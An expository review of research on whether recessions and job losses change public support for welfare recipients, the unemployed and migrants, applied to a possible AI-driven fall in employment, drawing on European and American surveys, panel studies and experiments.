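# Economic shocks and hostility toward welfare recipients, migrants and the unemployed during an AI transition

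## What makes people willing to support those without work?

Every rich democracy pays an income to some people who do not earn one, and raises much of the money from people who do. Earners' willingness to pay depends partly on the economy and partly on what they think of the recipients. Sociologists and political scientists have studied both influences for decades, mostly through surveys in Europe and North America and mostly in recessions that ended within a few years. If AI takes over a large share of paid work, many more people may depend on public money, and for much longer, than in those recessions.

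It is disputed whether a wave of job losses would make voters more or less willing to support people without work. Voters could become more generous because more of them can imagine needing help, or less generous because less money would have to be shared among more claimants.

### Who receives support, and in what form

A dependent population consists of people who live mainly on public support, or who others think do. In research on economic shocks, the term mainly refers to the unemployed, welfare recipients and migrants who claim benefits. Beliefs about who depends on support matter as much as who actually does. Wim van Oorschot's *Immigrants, Welfare and Deservingness* (2005) noted that migrants from outside the European Union made up a disproportionate share of benefit claimants in many European countries, partly because of language barriers and discrimination by employers. But answers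 to survey questions about "immigrants" also reflect opinions of migrants who have never claimed benefits. Pensioners are a useful comparison because they also live on public money, but hardly anyone resents them for it.

Governments pay these groups in several ways:

- **Social insurance** consists of benefits that people earn through past contributions. Unemployment insurance and most state pensions work like this.
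- **Targeted benefits**, also called means-tested, go only to people whose income or wealth is below a limit. Americans who speak of "welfare" usually mean these.
- **Universal benefits** go to everyone in a broad category, such as all children or all residents, whatever their income.
- **Universal basic income (UBI)** is a regular cash payment to every member of a society, with no means test and no work requirement.

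"Income guarantee" covers any public scheme meant to ensure a minimum income, with or without conditions, including both a strict means-tested minimum and a UBI.

One person can pass through more than one of these categories. A clerk who loses her job may draw unemployment insurance for some months and then move to a targeted benefit when it runs out. Her work history is the same, but she now belongs to a category that the public likes less.

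### How people judge a claimant

Researchers use the word deservingness for the public's judgement of whether a person or group ought to receive help. The standard account comes from van Oorschot (2000), in *Who should get what, and why?*, who drew on earlier studies to name five criteria:

- **Control:** people who seem responsible for their own hardship deserve less.
- **Attitude:** grateful, likeable and compliant people deserve more.
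- **Reciprocity:** people who have contributed before, or who may in future, deserve more.
- **Identity:** people who seem close to "us" deserve more.
- **Need:** people in greater hardship deserve more.

Four imaginary people show how the criteria combine. The entries below are stereotypes, since a stereotype is what most respondents have to go on.

| | Pensioner | Laid-off clerk | Long-term claimant | Recent migrant |
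|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nobody chooses to grow old | The employer cut the job | Doubts grow with each year out of work | Chose to come, so chose the risk |
| Attitude | Undemanding | No fixed image | Too comfortable on benefits | Must show willingness to fit in |
| Reciprocity | A working life of contributions | Years of contributions, more to come | Contributions few or long ago | Little or nothing yet |
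| Identity | Our parents, and ourselves later | A colleague or neighbour | A native, but remote from working life | An outsider |
| Need | Extra costs of old age | A sudden drop in income | Often severe | Often severe |

People are least willing to support welfare claimants and migrants because, although both groups are among the most in need, they do badly on almost every other criterion people use to judge who deserves help.

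Van Oorschot (2005) tested this reasoning on survey answers from 23,852 people in 18 European countries, who were asked in 1999 and 2000 how concerned they felt about the living conditions of four groups. In thirteen countries, people were most concerned about the elderly, followed by sick and disabled people, the unemployed and then immigrants. The order was the same in the other five, except that the elderly tied with sick and disabled people for first place. It was also much the same across sex, income and education, although unemployed respondents were as concerned about the unemployed as about disabled people. Concern is not quite the same as willingness to pay, but questions about money give similar results. *Have attitudes to disability benefits changed?* (de Vries and Baumberg Geiger, 2026) analysed a 2025 British survey in which 63% of respondents put disability benefits among their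 top two priorities for extra benefit spending and 53% put pensions there, while support for giving the unemployed that priority was close to a record low.

Questions of this kind group the clerk and the long-term claimant together as "unemployed", but experiments can separate them. In *A Recast Framework for Welfare Deservingness Perceptions*, Knotz, Gandenberger and colleagues (2021) asked 360 Americans and 400 Germans to each read eight short descriptions of invented unemployed men, all aged 35 and previously on average pay, and choose what percentage of his old salary each man should receive. Respondents gave about ten percentage points less to a man who had resigned rather than been laid off, and about ten less to one who was not looking for work. In both countries, they gave more to a man who had paid contributions for eight years instead of one. They usually gave less to men born abroad,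 though not to Austrians in Germany or Mexicans in the United States. Having dependants clearly helped only when the man had a partner and three children, and whether he sounded grateful made almost no difference. Knotz and colleagues concluded that attitude should be dropped from the list of criteria for deservingness, and that current effort should be a separate criterion from past contributions.

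Identity seems to matter even apart from contributions, which recent migrants have had little time to make. Naumann et al. (2024), in *The ethnic penalty in welfare deservingness*, asked people in Germany to set pensions for imaginary retirees. Natives granted less to those of foreign background even when income, years of contributions and number of children were the same. This result is hard to reconcile with the "deservingness heuristic", the main rival to the five criteria. *R.I.C.E.*, an earlier paper by Knotz, Gandenberger and colleagues (2020), describes this as the theory that humans evolved to feel compassion for the unlucky who try to contribute and anger at cheats. The theory accounts well for the gap between the clerk and the long-term claimant, but it does not obviously explain why a hard-working migrant should still come last.

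It is less certain how much these criteria matter in practice than the ranking suggests. In *The Deserving and the Undeserving*, Fink, Grand and Tiemann analysed an experiment in which more than 44,000 people in 23 European countries decided whether an unemployed person should lose benefits for turning down a job or unpaid community work. Describing the person as in their early twenties, in their fifties or a single parent shifted the answers consistently but only slightly, and hardly at all in several countries. Countries differed far more in their general readiness to punish. The descriptions varied little besides age and parenthood, so the experiment probably understates how much blame or foreign origin would matter. People may also be judging different things. *Mapping the meanings of welfare deservingness* (2026) reports that groups with different schooling, incomes and politics have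 fundamentally different things in mind when they think about who deserves welfare.

So the criteria explain how people rank groups better than they explain the overall level of generosity. That ranking looks nearly the same in Denmark and Hungary, and among the rich and the poor, so a four-point rise in unemployment is unlikely to reverse it. A downturn could, however, change the level of support for everyone or the size of the gaps between groups.

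### Four predictions for a downturn

The simplest prediction, based on self-interest, is that support for unemployment insurance should rise as more people risk losing their jobs, because they have more to gain from it. A research summary published by LSE (2019) puts this "pocketbook" motive first among the reasons why people in rich democracies want more social insurance. The best test is a panel study, which surveys the same people several times and can show whether their views change when they lose a job. It would count against the theory if people who lost their jobs did not become more supportive of benefits. A fall in support among the public as a whole would not refute it, because most people keep their jobs even in a bad recession. Margalit (2013) found that people in the United States who lost jobs became more favourable to welfare spending for a short time, while support in the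 population as a whole declined over the first four years of the Great Recession.

Worry about public finances may instead reduce support. Tax receipts fall and deficits grow in a recession, and voters may decide that the government cannot afford to be generous, whatever they think of the recipients. De Vries and Baumberg Geiger expect this pressure to reduce support for all kinds of welfare spending, perhaps most where people believe that spending has already risen. If support fell just as far in countries with healthy budgets, or fell sharply for the unemployed but not for equally expensive pensions, dislike of the recipients would be a better explanation than fiscal worry.

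Group threat theory predicts that when jobs and benefits grow scarce, natives come to see outsiders as competitors and want to keep what there is for themselves. The likely result is welfare chauvinism, which means supporting generous benefits for natives while wanting to restrict them for migrants. The theory would fail if hostility grew no faster where competition was fiercest, or if support for natives and migrants fell equally. Van Oorschot's European comparison gives it little support. Countries with higher unemployment did not place migrants further below the elderly (the correlation was 0.1, indistinguishable from zero), and neither did countries with more poverty. Richer countries did show a smaller gap. But the comparison covers only 18 countries at a single moment, and the theory is about places where unemployment has just risen sharply, not places that have lived with high unemployment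 for years.

The fourth prediction is the thermostatic response, in which the public wants less spending after spending has risen and more after it has fallen. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien named the idea in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). A voter who wants less welfare spending after a large increase may still prefer the same level as before, just as someone who turns the heating down in a warm room still prefers the same temperature. Benefit spending rises automatically in a recession as more people claim, so the thermostatic response implies that support for further increases should fall.

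If support fell without an earlier rise in spending, or kept rising as spending rose, that would count against the thermostat theory. De Vries and Baumberg Geiger add several complications. Voters may make allowances when spending rises because of an obvious outside shock. British pensions have become more generous and remain popular. People also react to what they think has happened to spending, and they may be mistaken. This last point is surely right, but it makes the theory much harder to refute, since almost any change of opinion can be attributed to some misperception.

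These mechanisms can operate together, and that causes most of the difficulty in reading the evidence. Surveys usually ask whether the government should spend more or less than now. The answer reflects a difference:

*wish for more spending = preferred level − current level*

A recession can raise the level of welfare spending people prefer, through self-interest, and the current level, through automatic payments. If both rise by the same amount, the survey shows no change, although the public has become more generous. If the current level rises faster, the public appears to have become less generous. After the financial crisis, some American commentators blamed the country's shift to the right on bad economic times, and The Monkey Cage's *The Public Is a Thermostat* (2010) replied that voters might simply be reacting to a more active government. National opinion and spending figures from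 one recession cannot settle which explanation is right. That requires panel studies, comparisons between countries, or questions about particular groups.

### Where an AI shock could differ

In an ordinary recession, output falls along with employment. AI could instead bring a jobless boom, in which output grows while employment falls. More people would then have a personal interest in supporting benefits, and the usual worry about public finances would not hold support back, at least if the government managed to tax the new output. A government that relies mainly on taxes on wages could run short of money during the boom. The thermostatic effect, in which support for spending falls as spending rises, might be the larger problem. Benefit spending normally falls when a recession ends and people return to work. If the jobs do not return, spending stays high, and voters may not tolerate that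 for ten years even if they would for two.

AI could also change who loses their jobs. It is hard to blame a clerk for losing her job because a machine or software now does the work, so she scores well on control, and usually on reciprocity. If she is educated, though, she may score lower on need. In *Welfare State Deservingness in the Era of Mass Higher Education*, Diessner, Durazzi and colleagues (2026) showed Americans pairs of recently laid-off workers, all of whom had earned about $60,000 a year, and asked which of the two should get more income assistance. A college degree cut a worker's chance of being chosen by ten percentage points. The penalty was more than twice as large among respondents who strongly believed that graduates easily find new jobs. Nearly 37% of unemployed Americans held a four-year degree at the start of 2026.

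Diessner and colleagues deliberately left AI out of their survey, which they ran in October 2024. They suggest that sympathy for graduates could grow if AI takes over their work, which fits the finding about beliefs, but they expect such beliefs to change slowly. Effort may be the harder criterion to meet. Respondents in the experiments by Knotz and colleagues (2021) penalised a man who had stopped looking for work about as heavily as one who had resigned. A displaced clerk who stops applying because nobody is hiring would look much like the long-term claimant to a stranger.

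## Do downturns harden views of the unemployed and of welfare recipients?

### People who lose their jobs

Margalit (2013), in *Explaining Social Policy Preferences*, measured how much losing a job raised Americans' support for welfare spending, and for how long. He followed the same national sample through four rounds of interviews from July 2007, before the financial crisis, to March 2011. Other things being equal, people who lost a job became 22 to 25 percentage points more likely to support higher welfare spending. A large drop in household income had a much smaller effect.

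Most earlier studies compared employed and unemployed people at a single point in time, so other differences between the groups, such as upbringing, could have explained the results. Margalit compared people's answers with their own earlier ones. He also checked whether those who lost their jobs had changed their political views in general, and found no comparable shift in their views on global warming or cultural values.

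The change was far larger among Republicans and independents than among Democrats, so the views of laid-off people on the left and right ended up closer together than before. This is partly because many Democrats already wanted more spending and had little room to move, but that does not explain the whole difference. Margalit's best guess is that Democrats who oppose welfare probably hold that view strongly, since they have already defied their own party over it. He admits that he cannot confirm this with his data.

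Once people found work again, their support for more spending fell, more often on the right than on the left. Margalit concludes that they had responded to a temporary need and had not changed their political outlook. He describes similar results from Linna Martén's analysis of panel interviews in the Swedish national election study. Swedes who lost a job became considerably more supportive of social insurance, but those who had found new work held much the same views as people who had never lost a job. A fall in income made little difference. Sweden has a far more generous welfare state than the United States, so the reaction does not seem to depend on limited welfare benefits.

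Cavaille and Neundorf (2016) nevertheless cite the American panel as evidence that people's material circumstances have only weak effects on their views. A shift of more than 20 points is large for the people affected, but it can have little effect on national opinion. If one adult in twenty loses a job and support among them rises by 25 points, national support rises by only 1.25 points. A fall of about 1.3 points among everyone else would cancel that out.

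By the same arithmetic, national support would rise by about six points if AI displaced one adult in four, and less of the increase would fade if few of those displaced found new work. This assumes that people would react to displacement as Americans reacted to layoffs in 2009, when they could expect the job market to recover and most of their neighbours were still working. Nobody has followed a large group of people who had good reason to think they would never work again.

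### People who keep their jobs

In Margalit's panel, support for welfare fell most sharply among Republicans, and the overall fall came from people the crisis had not hurt. He suspected that they were worried about the deficit and future taxes. Barnes and Hicks (2015) modeled and tested this explanation in *Risk, Recession, and Declining Popular Demand for the Welfare State*.

Their argument does not require voters to become meaner. It treats welfare as insurance that a whole society buys together. In a recession fewer people pay in, so the same tax rate pays for a smaller benefit, and the insurance becomes worse value for money. In the model, the government taxes all earnings at the rate *t* and pays everyone the same benefit:

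*benefit = t × Y × E / (1 + t)*

Here *Y* is the average income of people in work and *E* is the share of the population in work. Dividing by 1 + *t* allows for people working less when taxes are higher. If *E* falls, the benefit falls too unless the government raises the tax rate. For a person who earns *y* when employed and has a probability *p* of being in work, the preferred tax rate is:

*preferred t = y(1 − p) / [y(1 + p) − Y × E]*

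A recession has two opposing effects on the tax rate a person wants. If her own job becomes less secure (a lower *p*), she wants a higher rate because she is more likely to need the benefit. If national employment falls (a lower *E*), she wants a lower rate because the benefit is worse value for the tax she pays.

In the model, a worker on average pay whose own risk of unemployment is 5%, the same as the national rate, prefers a tax rate of 5%. If national unemployment rises to 8% but her own risk stays at 5%, her preferred rate falls to about 4.9%. If her own risk also rises to 8%, her preferred rate rises to 8%. The effect of national unemployment is therefore tiny, and an increase in her own risk from 5% to just 5.2% would outweigh it.

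This is a problem for the explanation, because average support for taxing and spending fell in both Britain and the United States once the crisis began. Barnes and Hicks use the model only to predict the direction of effects, and warn that their relative size depends on the model's exact mathematical form. They also note that most British workers faced only a slightly higher risk of unemployment, while a sizeable minority faced a much higher one. This uneven risk helps explain the fall in support, but probably not all of it. Either voters worry about public finances much more than the model implies, or something else also turned them against spending.

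The first test used the British Election Study, which questioned a panel of voters five times between 2005 and 2010. Respondents placed themselves on a scale from cutting taxes a lot and spending much less on health and social services to raising taxes a lot and spending much more. Barnes and Hicks combined these answers with unemployment rates for each respondent's occupation and for the country. As they had predicted, support for higher taxes and spending was greater when national employment and average incomes were higher, and lower among people with higher personal incomes. In the version with the most controls, people in safer occupations also wanted less spending. The difference between a fairly safe occupation and a fairly risky one was about three points on a 100-point scale, and the effect of the rise in national unemployment was about as large.

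These results are less firm than the thousands of respondents suggest, because the surveys covered only five dates. Anything else that changed in Britain between 2005 and 2010 could be mistaken for an effect of the economy. When Barnes and Hicks looked just at changes within each person, only the effect of average income remained statistically clear. The crisis also hit Britain under a Labour government, which might have discredited public spending by association. But Barnes and Hicks got similar results from Margalit's data on the United States, where a Republican government took much of the blame.

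A 2011 Eurobarometer survey of about 22,000 people in 32 European countries provides a more direct test of the budget explanation. People who thought the national economy or job market was bad were more likely to consider cutting the deficit urgent, while people whose own finances or job prospects were bad were less likely to. General gloominess cannot easily explain this pattern, because a gloomy person would rate both the country and their own situation poorly. The effects were small. Rating the economy "rather bad" instead of "very bad" reduced the chance of being in the most worried group by almost two percentage points, roughly the difference between office employees and small business owners. The survey also didn't ask about benefits, so it shows that bad times make people worry about the deficit but not that this worry makes them want to cut benefits.

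Both tests concern taxes, spending and debt, not views of the people who receive benefits. If worry about public finances is the main cause, support should recover when the budget does. In a jobless boom, the outcome would depend on total taxable income, *Y × E*. If employment fell by a fifth, taxable income per remaining worker would have to rise by a quarter to fund the same benefit at the same tax rate.

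### When unemployment rises but output does not fall

Output and employment usually fall together, so it is hard to tell which one changes people's views. Uunk and van Oorschot (2019), in *Going with the Flow?*, tried to separate their effects using Dutch surveys from 1975 to 2010. Different people answered each survey, so the data show how public opinion changed but not how individuals changed their views. They measured solidarity by whether respondents thought benefits for the unemployed were insufficient.

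Uunk and van Oorschot found that solidarity was higher in years when unemployment was higher, but lower in years when the economy was shrinking, whatever the unemployment rate. Both effects differed little between social groups.

Uunk and van Oorschot could separate the effects of unemployment and economic growth because unemployment lags output. Output drops at the start of a recession, while unemployment keeps rising for some time and stays high well into the recovery. The first year of a recession may therefore combine shrinking output with low unemployment, and years of recovery combine growth with high unemployment. Their statistical model included both measures and each respondent's characteristics, so the estimate for one measure in effect compares years in which the other was similar. They also included the level of GDP, which rose almost in a straight line over the period and so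 accounted for any long-term trend in opinion.

In analyses using economic conditions from one or two years earlier, the effect of a downturn was weaker but the effect of unemployment was unchanged. People's reaction to a shrinking economy seems to come quickly and then fade, while their sympathy for the unemployed lasts longer.

The estimate for downturns nevertheless rests on very little data. The number of survey years matters more than the number of respondents when estimating the effect of the national economy, and the Dutch economy was shrinking in only a few of those years. Uunk and van Oorschot found signs that unemployment increased solidarity more in good economic times, but they had too few downturns to test this properly. They also did not separately correct for the tendency of opinion in one year to resemble opinion the year before, which can make results look more certain than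 they are.

The simplest explanation for why high unemployment would make people more sympathetic is that it is harder to blame someone for being out of work when many others are too. Uunk and van Oorschot cite Eardley and Matheson (1999), who studied Australian opinion over 20 years and found that when unemployment was higher, fewer people thought the unemployed did not want to work, a fairly strong correlation of −0.60.

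The Dutch results are the most encouraging evidence from past downturns for an AI transition, since a jobless boom would combine high unemployment with growth. But in the Netherlands, that combination mostly occurred during recoveries, when people could expect the unemployed to find work soon.

### Why other countries give different answers

In Finland, by contrast, high unemployment seemed to harden views of people on social assistance, the means-tested benefit of last resort. Kuivalainen and Erola's *Swinging support?* (2015) analysed survey answers from almost 7,000 working-age people in 1995, 2000, 2005 and 2010. Respondents said whether they thought recipients were truly needy, whether they were lazy and whether many of them cheated. Attitudes were harsher when unemployment was higher and growth was slower. A rise of ten percentage points in unemployment went with attitudes about 0.3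 standard deviations harsher, roughly the gap between the self-employed and senior professionals.

The four Finnish surveys are weak evidence that unemployment hardens attitudes. They cover only four combinations of unemployment and growth, and Finns became more sympathetic from each survey to the next. In 1995, two thirds agreed that recipients really needed the money, compared with about three quarters in the 2000s. Unemployment had peaked just before the 1995 survey, so any gradual softening over the next 15 years would look like an effect of falling unemployment. Attitudes were most favourable in 2010, soon after the financial crisis had caused a large fall in output. Finland's economy was also growing in all four survey years, so the comparison is between faster and slower growth and provides little evidence about recessions.

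The Finnish differences between individuals are more informative. Unemployed people viewed recipients more favourably, and so, to a lesser extent, did people with an unemployed spouse, even after allowing for household income. Unemployment in the previous five years made no difference among people who were no longer out of work, which fits the fading effect in the United States and Sweden.

Working-class Finns were harsher than professionals, and the gap was larger when growth was slow. The self-employed were the harshest group overall, but they became more sympathetic in slow years. Kuivalainen and Erola suggest that hardship makes the people most exposed to it less altruistic, and they mention an older British argument that people just above the poverty line see claimants as competitors. With only four surveys, the link between the class gap and growth could easily be a coincidence. If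 it is real, the people most likely to become claimants might be the first to turn against them in a downturn.

Elsewhere in Europe, support for the welfare state rose on average after the 2008 crash. In *Economic Downturns and Public Support for the Welfare State*, Ervasti, Goul Andersen and Hjerm (2013) used interview dates in the European Social Survey to track how answers changed during the crisis. They also compared Danish surveys from 2007 and 2011 and followed a Danish panel from 2009 to 2011. They found that Danes had come to expect less of the welfare state and were more conscious of the crisis. They distinguish this from resentment, in which people become less willing to share their income. Someone who stops asking for better services because the country is in trouble may answer a question about spending the same way as someone who is tired of paying for other people, but only the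 first is likely to change their mind when the economy recovers.

The broadest comparison also found that hard times increase support for state provision. *Economic Conditions and Public Attitudes Towards Welfare State Policies* (Blekesaune, 2006) compared opinion in 39 countries at two or three points between about 1990 and 2000. When employment fell by ten percentage points, the average answer moved 0.36 points on a ten-point scale towards the view that the state should provide for people, and 0.44 points towards making incomes more equal. Changes in respondents' own employment accounted for only about a fifth of the first shift and almost none of the second, so people whose own situation had not changed must also have moved.

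Barnes and Hicks found the reverse among British voters. The choice of countries may be one reason for the difference. Blekesaune's 39 countries included Russia, Bulgaria and several others that had recently abandoned communism, as well as much poorer countries such as India and Nigeria. In Eastern Europe in the 1990s, employment fell as governments introduced market reforms, and disappointment with those reforms could have made people look to the state again. People in a rich country with an established welfare state may react differently.

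The studies also used different questions. Blekesaune's respondents said who should, in principle, be responsible for providing for people, while members of the British panel said whether they wanted taxes and spending to change from current levels. Dutch respondents judged whether a particular benefit was high enough, and Finnish respondents judged the character of people receiving a different benefit. In a recession, the same voter could believe that the state should look after the unemployed and that their benefits are too low, but also that taxes should not go up this year and that some claimants cheat. She could appear more or less generous than before, depending on which of these opinions a study measured.

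Differences in wording and country probably explain much of the disagreement, but not all of it. Barnes and Hicks list conflicting results from the United States alone. Erikson and colleagues (2002) found that rising unemployment moved American opinion to the left, whereas Kenworthy and Owens (2011) found that recessions over about 40 years had hardly affected it. Support for welfare spending fell in Margalit's panel. A recession probably has no fixed effect on overall public opinion about welfare, and much probably depends on whether voters are paying more attention to the unemployed or to the budget.

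A turn against spending may not last long either. Johannes Lindvall compared elections after the crises of 1929 and 2008. According to the Comparative Politics Newsletter (2013), he found that right-of-centre parties did better at first but had lost most of their advantage within three years. Votes are only a rough guide to views on welfare, since voters may simply want a different government. Even a shift this short can harm people whose benefits a new government cuts.

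### What moved British opinion

Repeating the same question in one country over many years avoids many of these problems. Since 1987, the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) has regularly asked people in Britain whether the government should spend more on welfare benefits for the poor, even if it leads to higher taxes. Agreement was 27% in 2009, half its 1987 level, and rose to 44% by 2017. It was 27% again in the 2025 round of NatCen's British Social Attitudes survey, reported in *BSA 43*.

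These swings look like a thermostatic response. Support was low after years of rising public spending under Labour, rose while Conservative-led governments cut benefits, and fell again after the state expanded in the pandemic. If the response is thermostatic, support should have moved in the opposite direction to benefit spending each time. The figures for both come from de Vries and Baumberg Geiger. In the table, spending covers benefits for children and working-age people, and net support is the percentage who agreed with spending more minus the percentage who disagreed.

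| Period | Benefit spending (% of GDP) | Net support for more spending | Fits a thermostat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 to 1995 | 3.5 to 5.1 | +45 to +27 | Yes |
| 1995 to 1999 | 5.1 to 4.4 | +27 to +12 | No |
| 1999 to 2003 | 4.4 to 4.8 | +12 to +18 | No |
| 2003 to 2007 | 4.8 to 4.6 | +18 to −2 | No |
| 2007 to 2009 | 4.6 to 5.7 | −2 to −16 | Yes |
| 2009 to 2019 | 5.7 to 4.3 | −16 to +18 | Yes |
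| 2019 to 2025 | 4.3 to 4.8 | +18 to −15 | Only partly |

The thermostat model best fits the decade after 2009, when spending fell steadily and support rose by 34 points. NatCen's *BSA 40* reports that anti-welfare attitudes fell by a similar amount in all groups, including among readers of different newspapers. This is what we would expect if people were reacting to something they could all see, such as benefit cuts.

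The explanation that people simply react to spending works worst for the years around the turn of the century. Between 1995 and 1999, and again between 2003 and 2007, spending and support fell together. De Vries and Baumberg Geiger attribute much of this to politics. In the late 1990s Labour's leaders began to talk much more harshly about benefits, and newspapers ran headlines about "scroungers". *BSA 40* notes that the change in opinion came largely from Labour voters. This is a good reason to think that the party's message mattered, since it is hard to see why Labour voters would have reacted so much more than others to spending alone.

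Political rhetoric cannot explain the whole decline, though. Net support had already fallen from +45 in 1989 to +17 in 1996, the year before Labour took office, and benefit spending had risen sharply after the recession of the early 1990s. The thermostat reasonably explains that earlier fall. Labour's leaders may also have been partly following their voters when they changed their language, and opinion figures alone cannot show who moved first.

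Views of the unemployed hardened while the economy was doing well. In 1998, when NatCen asked about spending on benefits for unemployed people in particular, the share wanting more was 14 points below the share wanting less. The gap had grown to 40 points by 2008 and was 36 points in 2011, although unemployment had risen from 5.3% in 2007 to 8.0%. NatCen did not ask this question in 2009 or 2010, so it could have missed a brief change, but there is no sign that the recession made people lastingly more hostile to the unemployed.

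This fits the Dutch and Australian evidence that people blame the unemployed more when jobs are easy to find. If output is growing and overall unemployment is still low, the first people to lose their jobs to AI may look as if they are not trying hard enough. The public might become more sympathetic only after many more people had lost their jobs, and by then the government could already have made benefits harder to claim.

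The fall in support for welfare spending between 2007 and 2009 is impossible to attribute to a single cause. More people claimed benefits, spending rose by more than a percentage point of GDP, and the deficit grew. Support would be expected to fall both because people tend to want less additional spending when spending rises (the thermostatic effect) and because they worry about public finances. Labour's rhetoric may also still have been influencing opinion.

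Net support has fallen by 33 points since 2019, and the level of benefit spending does not account for the fall. Spending was 4.8% of GDP in both 2003 and 2025, but net support was +18 in 2003 and −15 in 2025. Party messages do not obviously explain the fall either, since it was similar among supporters of left-wing parties (32 points) and right-wing parties (35 points). Some of the fall may be due to NatCen's switch from face-to-face interviews to mainly online surveys, because people may be more willing to express harsh opinions without an interviewer in the room. Net support dropped by 12 points between 2019, when NatCen last interviewed people face to face, and 2020, when it began surveying them mainly online.

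Net support still fell by another 21 points between 2020 and 2025, with no such change in method, while benefit spending fell from its pandemic peak of 5.4% of GDP. De Vries and Baumberg Geiger suggest that people believe welfare spending is rising, though it has been fairly flat, and that the higher cost of living has made them less willing to pay taxes for it. NatCen suggests a broader thermostat effect, in which people react to the size of the state as a whole. The share of people who wanted higher taxes and more spending on health, education and social benefits fell from 55% in 2022 to 36% in 2025, and the share who wanted to cut both rose from 8% to a record 19%.

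NatCen's explanation fits these figures better than one based on benefit spending alone. Under that explanation, an income guarantee could lose support without becoming more expensive if taxes rose to pay for hospitals or defence.

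## Do economic shocks turn people against migrants?

Even in good times, Europeans are less concerned for migrants than for the old, the sick or the unemployed. Many people expect a recession to widen this gap, because jobs grow scarce and budgets shrink. Studies of whole countries seem to support this, but studies of individuals have mostly found that a person's own economic position has little to do with their views on immigration.

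### Whole countries and single people

Economic shocks turn national opinion against migrants less than is often assumed. *Immigration, Public Opinion and the Recession in Europe* (Hatton, 2016) tracked opinion in 20 countries through six rounds of the European Social Survey, from 2002 to 2012. When people were asked to rate immigration's effect on the economy from 0 (bad) to 10 (good), the average answer fell from 4.93 in 2008 to 4.70 in 2010, then rose to 4.97 by 2012. Opinion also worsened and then recovered on five other questions, which covered admitting more immigrants and their effect on culture and the country in general. The average answer to the economic question fell further in Spain, Greece, Portugal and Ireland, which had some of the worst recessions.

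Hatton then looked for the national conditions that moved opinion, in effect comparing each country with itself over time. When he considered unemployment alone, each extra percentage point went with an answer 0.06 points lower on the economic question. That effect shrank by more than half once he allowed for the share of immigrants in the population and the share of GDP spent on social benefits, and unemployment then made no clear difference to the other five questions. Higher benefit spending went with more negative answers to all six questions, and the budget deficit showed a similar pattern, so Hatton thinks people were worried about taxes and the public finances. The effect of benefit spending was modest, though. Spending rose by about two percentage points of GDP over the recession, which lowered opinion by at most 0.2 points.

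A large income guarantee would raise benefit spending by much more than that. By Hatton's estimate, an increase of ten percentage points of GDP would lower answers to the economic question by about 0.9 points, roughly the gap between Germany and Slovenia. An increase that large is far outside the range of his data. Benefit spending in his data also rose during a slump, and deficits grew with it, so a guarantee funded by taxing a booming AI industry might worry voters less.

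A recession also limits hostility by discouraging migrants from coming. Net immigration to 23 European countries reached 2.4 million in 2007 and fell steeply over the next two years. Unemployment rose more among migrants who stayed than among natives. In 15 Western European countries, it went from 9.1% to 16.3% among foreign-born men between 2008 and 2012, and from 5.3% to 9.9% among native men. It is hard to say whether a jobless boom would also discourage migrants. There would be few jobs to come for, but the gap in living standards between rich and poor countries might grow.

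*Public Attitudes Toward Immigration* (Hainmueller and Hopkins, 2014) reviewed about 100 studies from more than two dozen countries and found little support for the theory that people oppose immigrants who compete with them for work. This theory, the starting point for research on individuals, predicts that a native with few qualifications will oppose low-skilled immigrants, who may push down her wages, and welcome foreign engineers. It predicts the opposite preferences for a native engineer. In 22 European countries, however, better-qualified natives were more favourable to immigrants of every skill level. In an American experiment that varied the immigrants' skills at random, people were no more opposed to immigrants with skills like their own than to others.

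A larger experiment by Iyengar, Aalberg and colleagues, with more than 18,000 interviews in 11 countries, had much the same result. Respondents read short descriptions of immigrants with different jobs, skin tones and countries of origin. In every country, both poorer and richer natives preferred the higher-skilled immigrants.

Hainmueller and Hopkins describe a study that found an exception. In American counties with many technology firms, native workers in the industry were 7 to 10 percentage points more opposed than other workers to granting visas to foreign technology workers. The study's designers chose a setting where competition was most visible, and fewer than 5% of American workers are in that industry, so they treated the result as an upper limit. AI could make such cases more common. If it leaves fewer openings for programmers, those who remain would have a more obvious reason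 to object to visas for skilled workers.

Most people, though, judge immigration by how they think it affects the country. Hainmueller and Hopkins conclude that these concerns are mostly about culture and to a lesser extent about the national economy. This partly resolves the conflict between the two kinds of study, because a national slump can change the minds of people who have lost nothing themselves. This fits Hatton's finding that opinion shifted by much the same amount in different social groups.

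### What a layoff does

Most of the studies of individuals compared different people at a single moment. *Personal Economic Shocks and Public Opposition to Unauthorized Immigration* (Hopkins, Margalit and Solodoch, 2023) instead used a panel study that surveyed Americans in 15 rounds between October 2007 and October 2020. From 2012, respondents placed themselves on a seven-point scale, with returning illegal immigrants to their native countries at one end and creating a path to citizenship at the other. Hopkins and colleagues counted everyone on the deportation side of the midpoint as supporting deportation.

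People counted as having lost a job if they were unemployed when surveyed but had been employed in the previous survey. Among employed people, 40.7% supported deportation. Losing a job raised support by 6.7 percentage points. A fall of at least a quarter in household income, which may often mean that a spouse has lost a job, raised it by 3.8 points.

When they simply compared the unemployed with the employed, as earlier studies had done, they found no consistent difference. Unemployed people made up 3.5% of the observations and recent job losers 1.5%, so most of the unemployed had not just lost a job. Earlier studies may have missed a real effect because they grouped recent job losers with everyone else who was out of work.

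The effect on national opinion is small. If 1.5% of people become 6.7 points more likely to support deportation, national support rises by 0.1 points. Even if AI displaced one adult in four, the increase would be about 1.7 points. Using Margalit's earlier estimates, the same calculation gave a rise of about six points in support for welfare spending. On these figures, mass layoffs would increase laid-off people's support for welfare more than their hostility toward migrants.

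But Americans mostly answered these questions before the pandemic, while the economy was growing and layoffs were isolated events. People who lose their jobs along with many of their neighbors might react less strongly, because they have less reason to feel humiliated, or more strongly, because politicians would offer them someone to blame.

### Competition or blame

If competition for work turned people against immigrants, some people who lost their jobs should have reacted more strongly than others. Hopkins and colleagues tested several such predictions.

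| If competition for jobs were the cause | Result in the panel |
|---|---|
| Less-educated workers, who compete most with unauthorized immigrants, would react more | No clear difference |
| Union members, who tend to have better protection after a layoff, would react less | No clear difference |
| People in counties with high unemployment would react more | No clear difference; if anything, they reacted less |
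| People in counties with many immigrants would react more | No clear difference; if anything, they reacted less |
| Finding a new job would soften people's views | Almost no change |

The effect varied by race and sex. White respondents were 17 points more opposed to unauthorized immigration after a layoff, while the views of other respondents did not clearly change. The 17-point figure comes from a different statistical model than the average of 6.7, so the two are not directly comparable. Men reacted more than women, and white men reacted most. In a separate panel of Asian Americans and Latinos, those who lost a job became less hostile to immigration.

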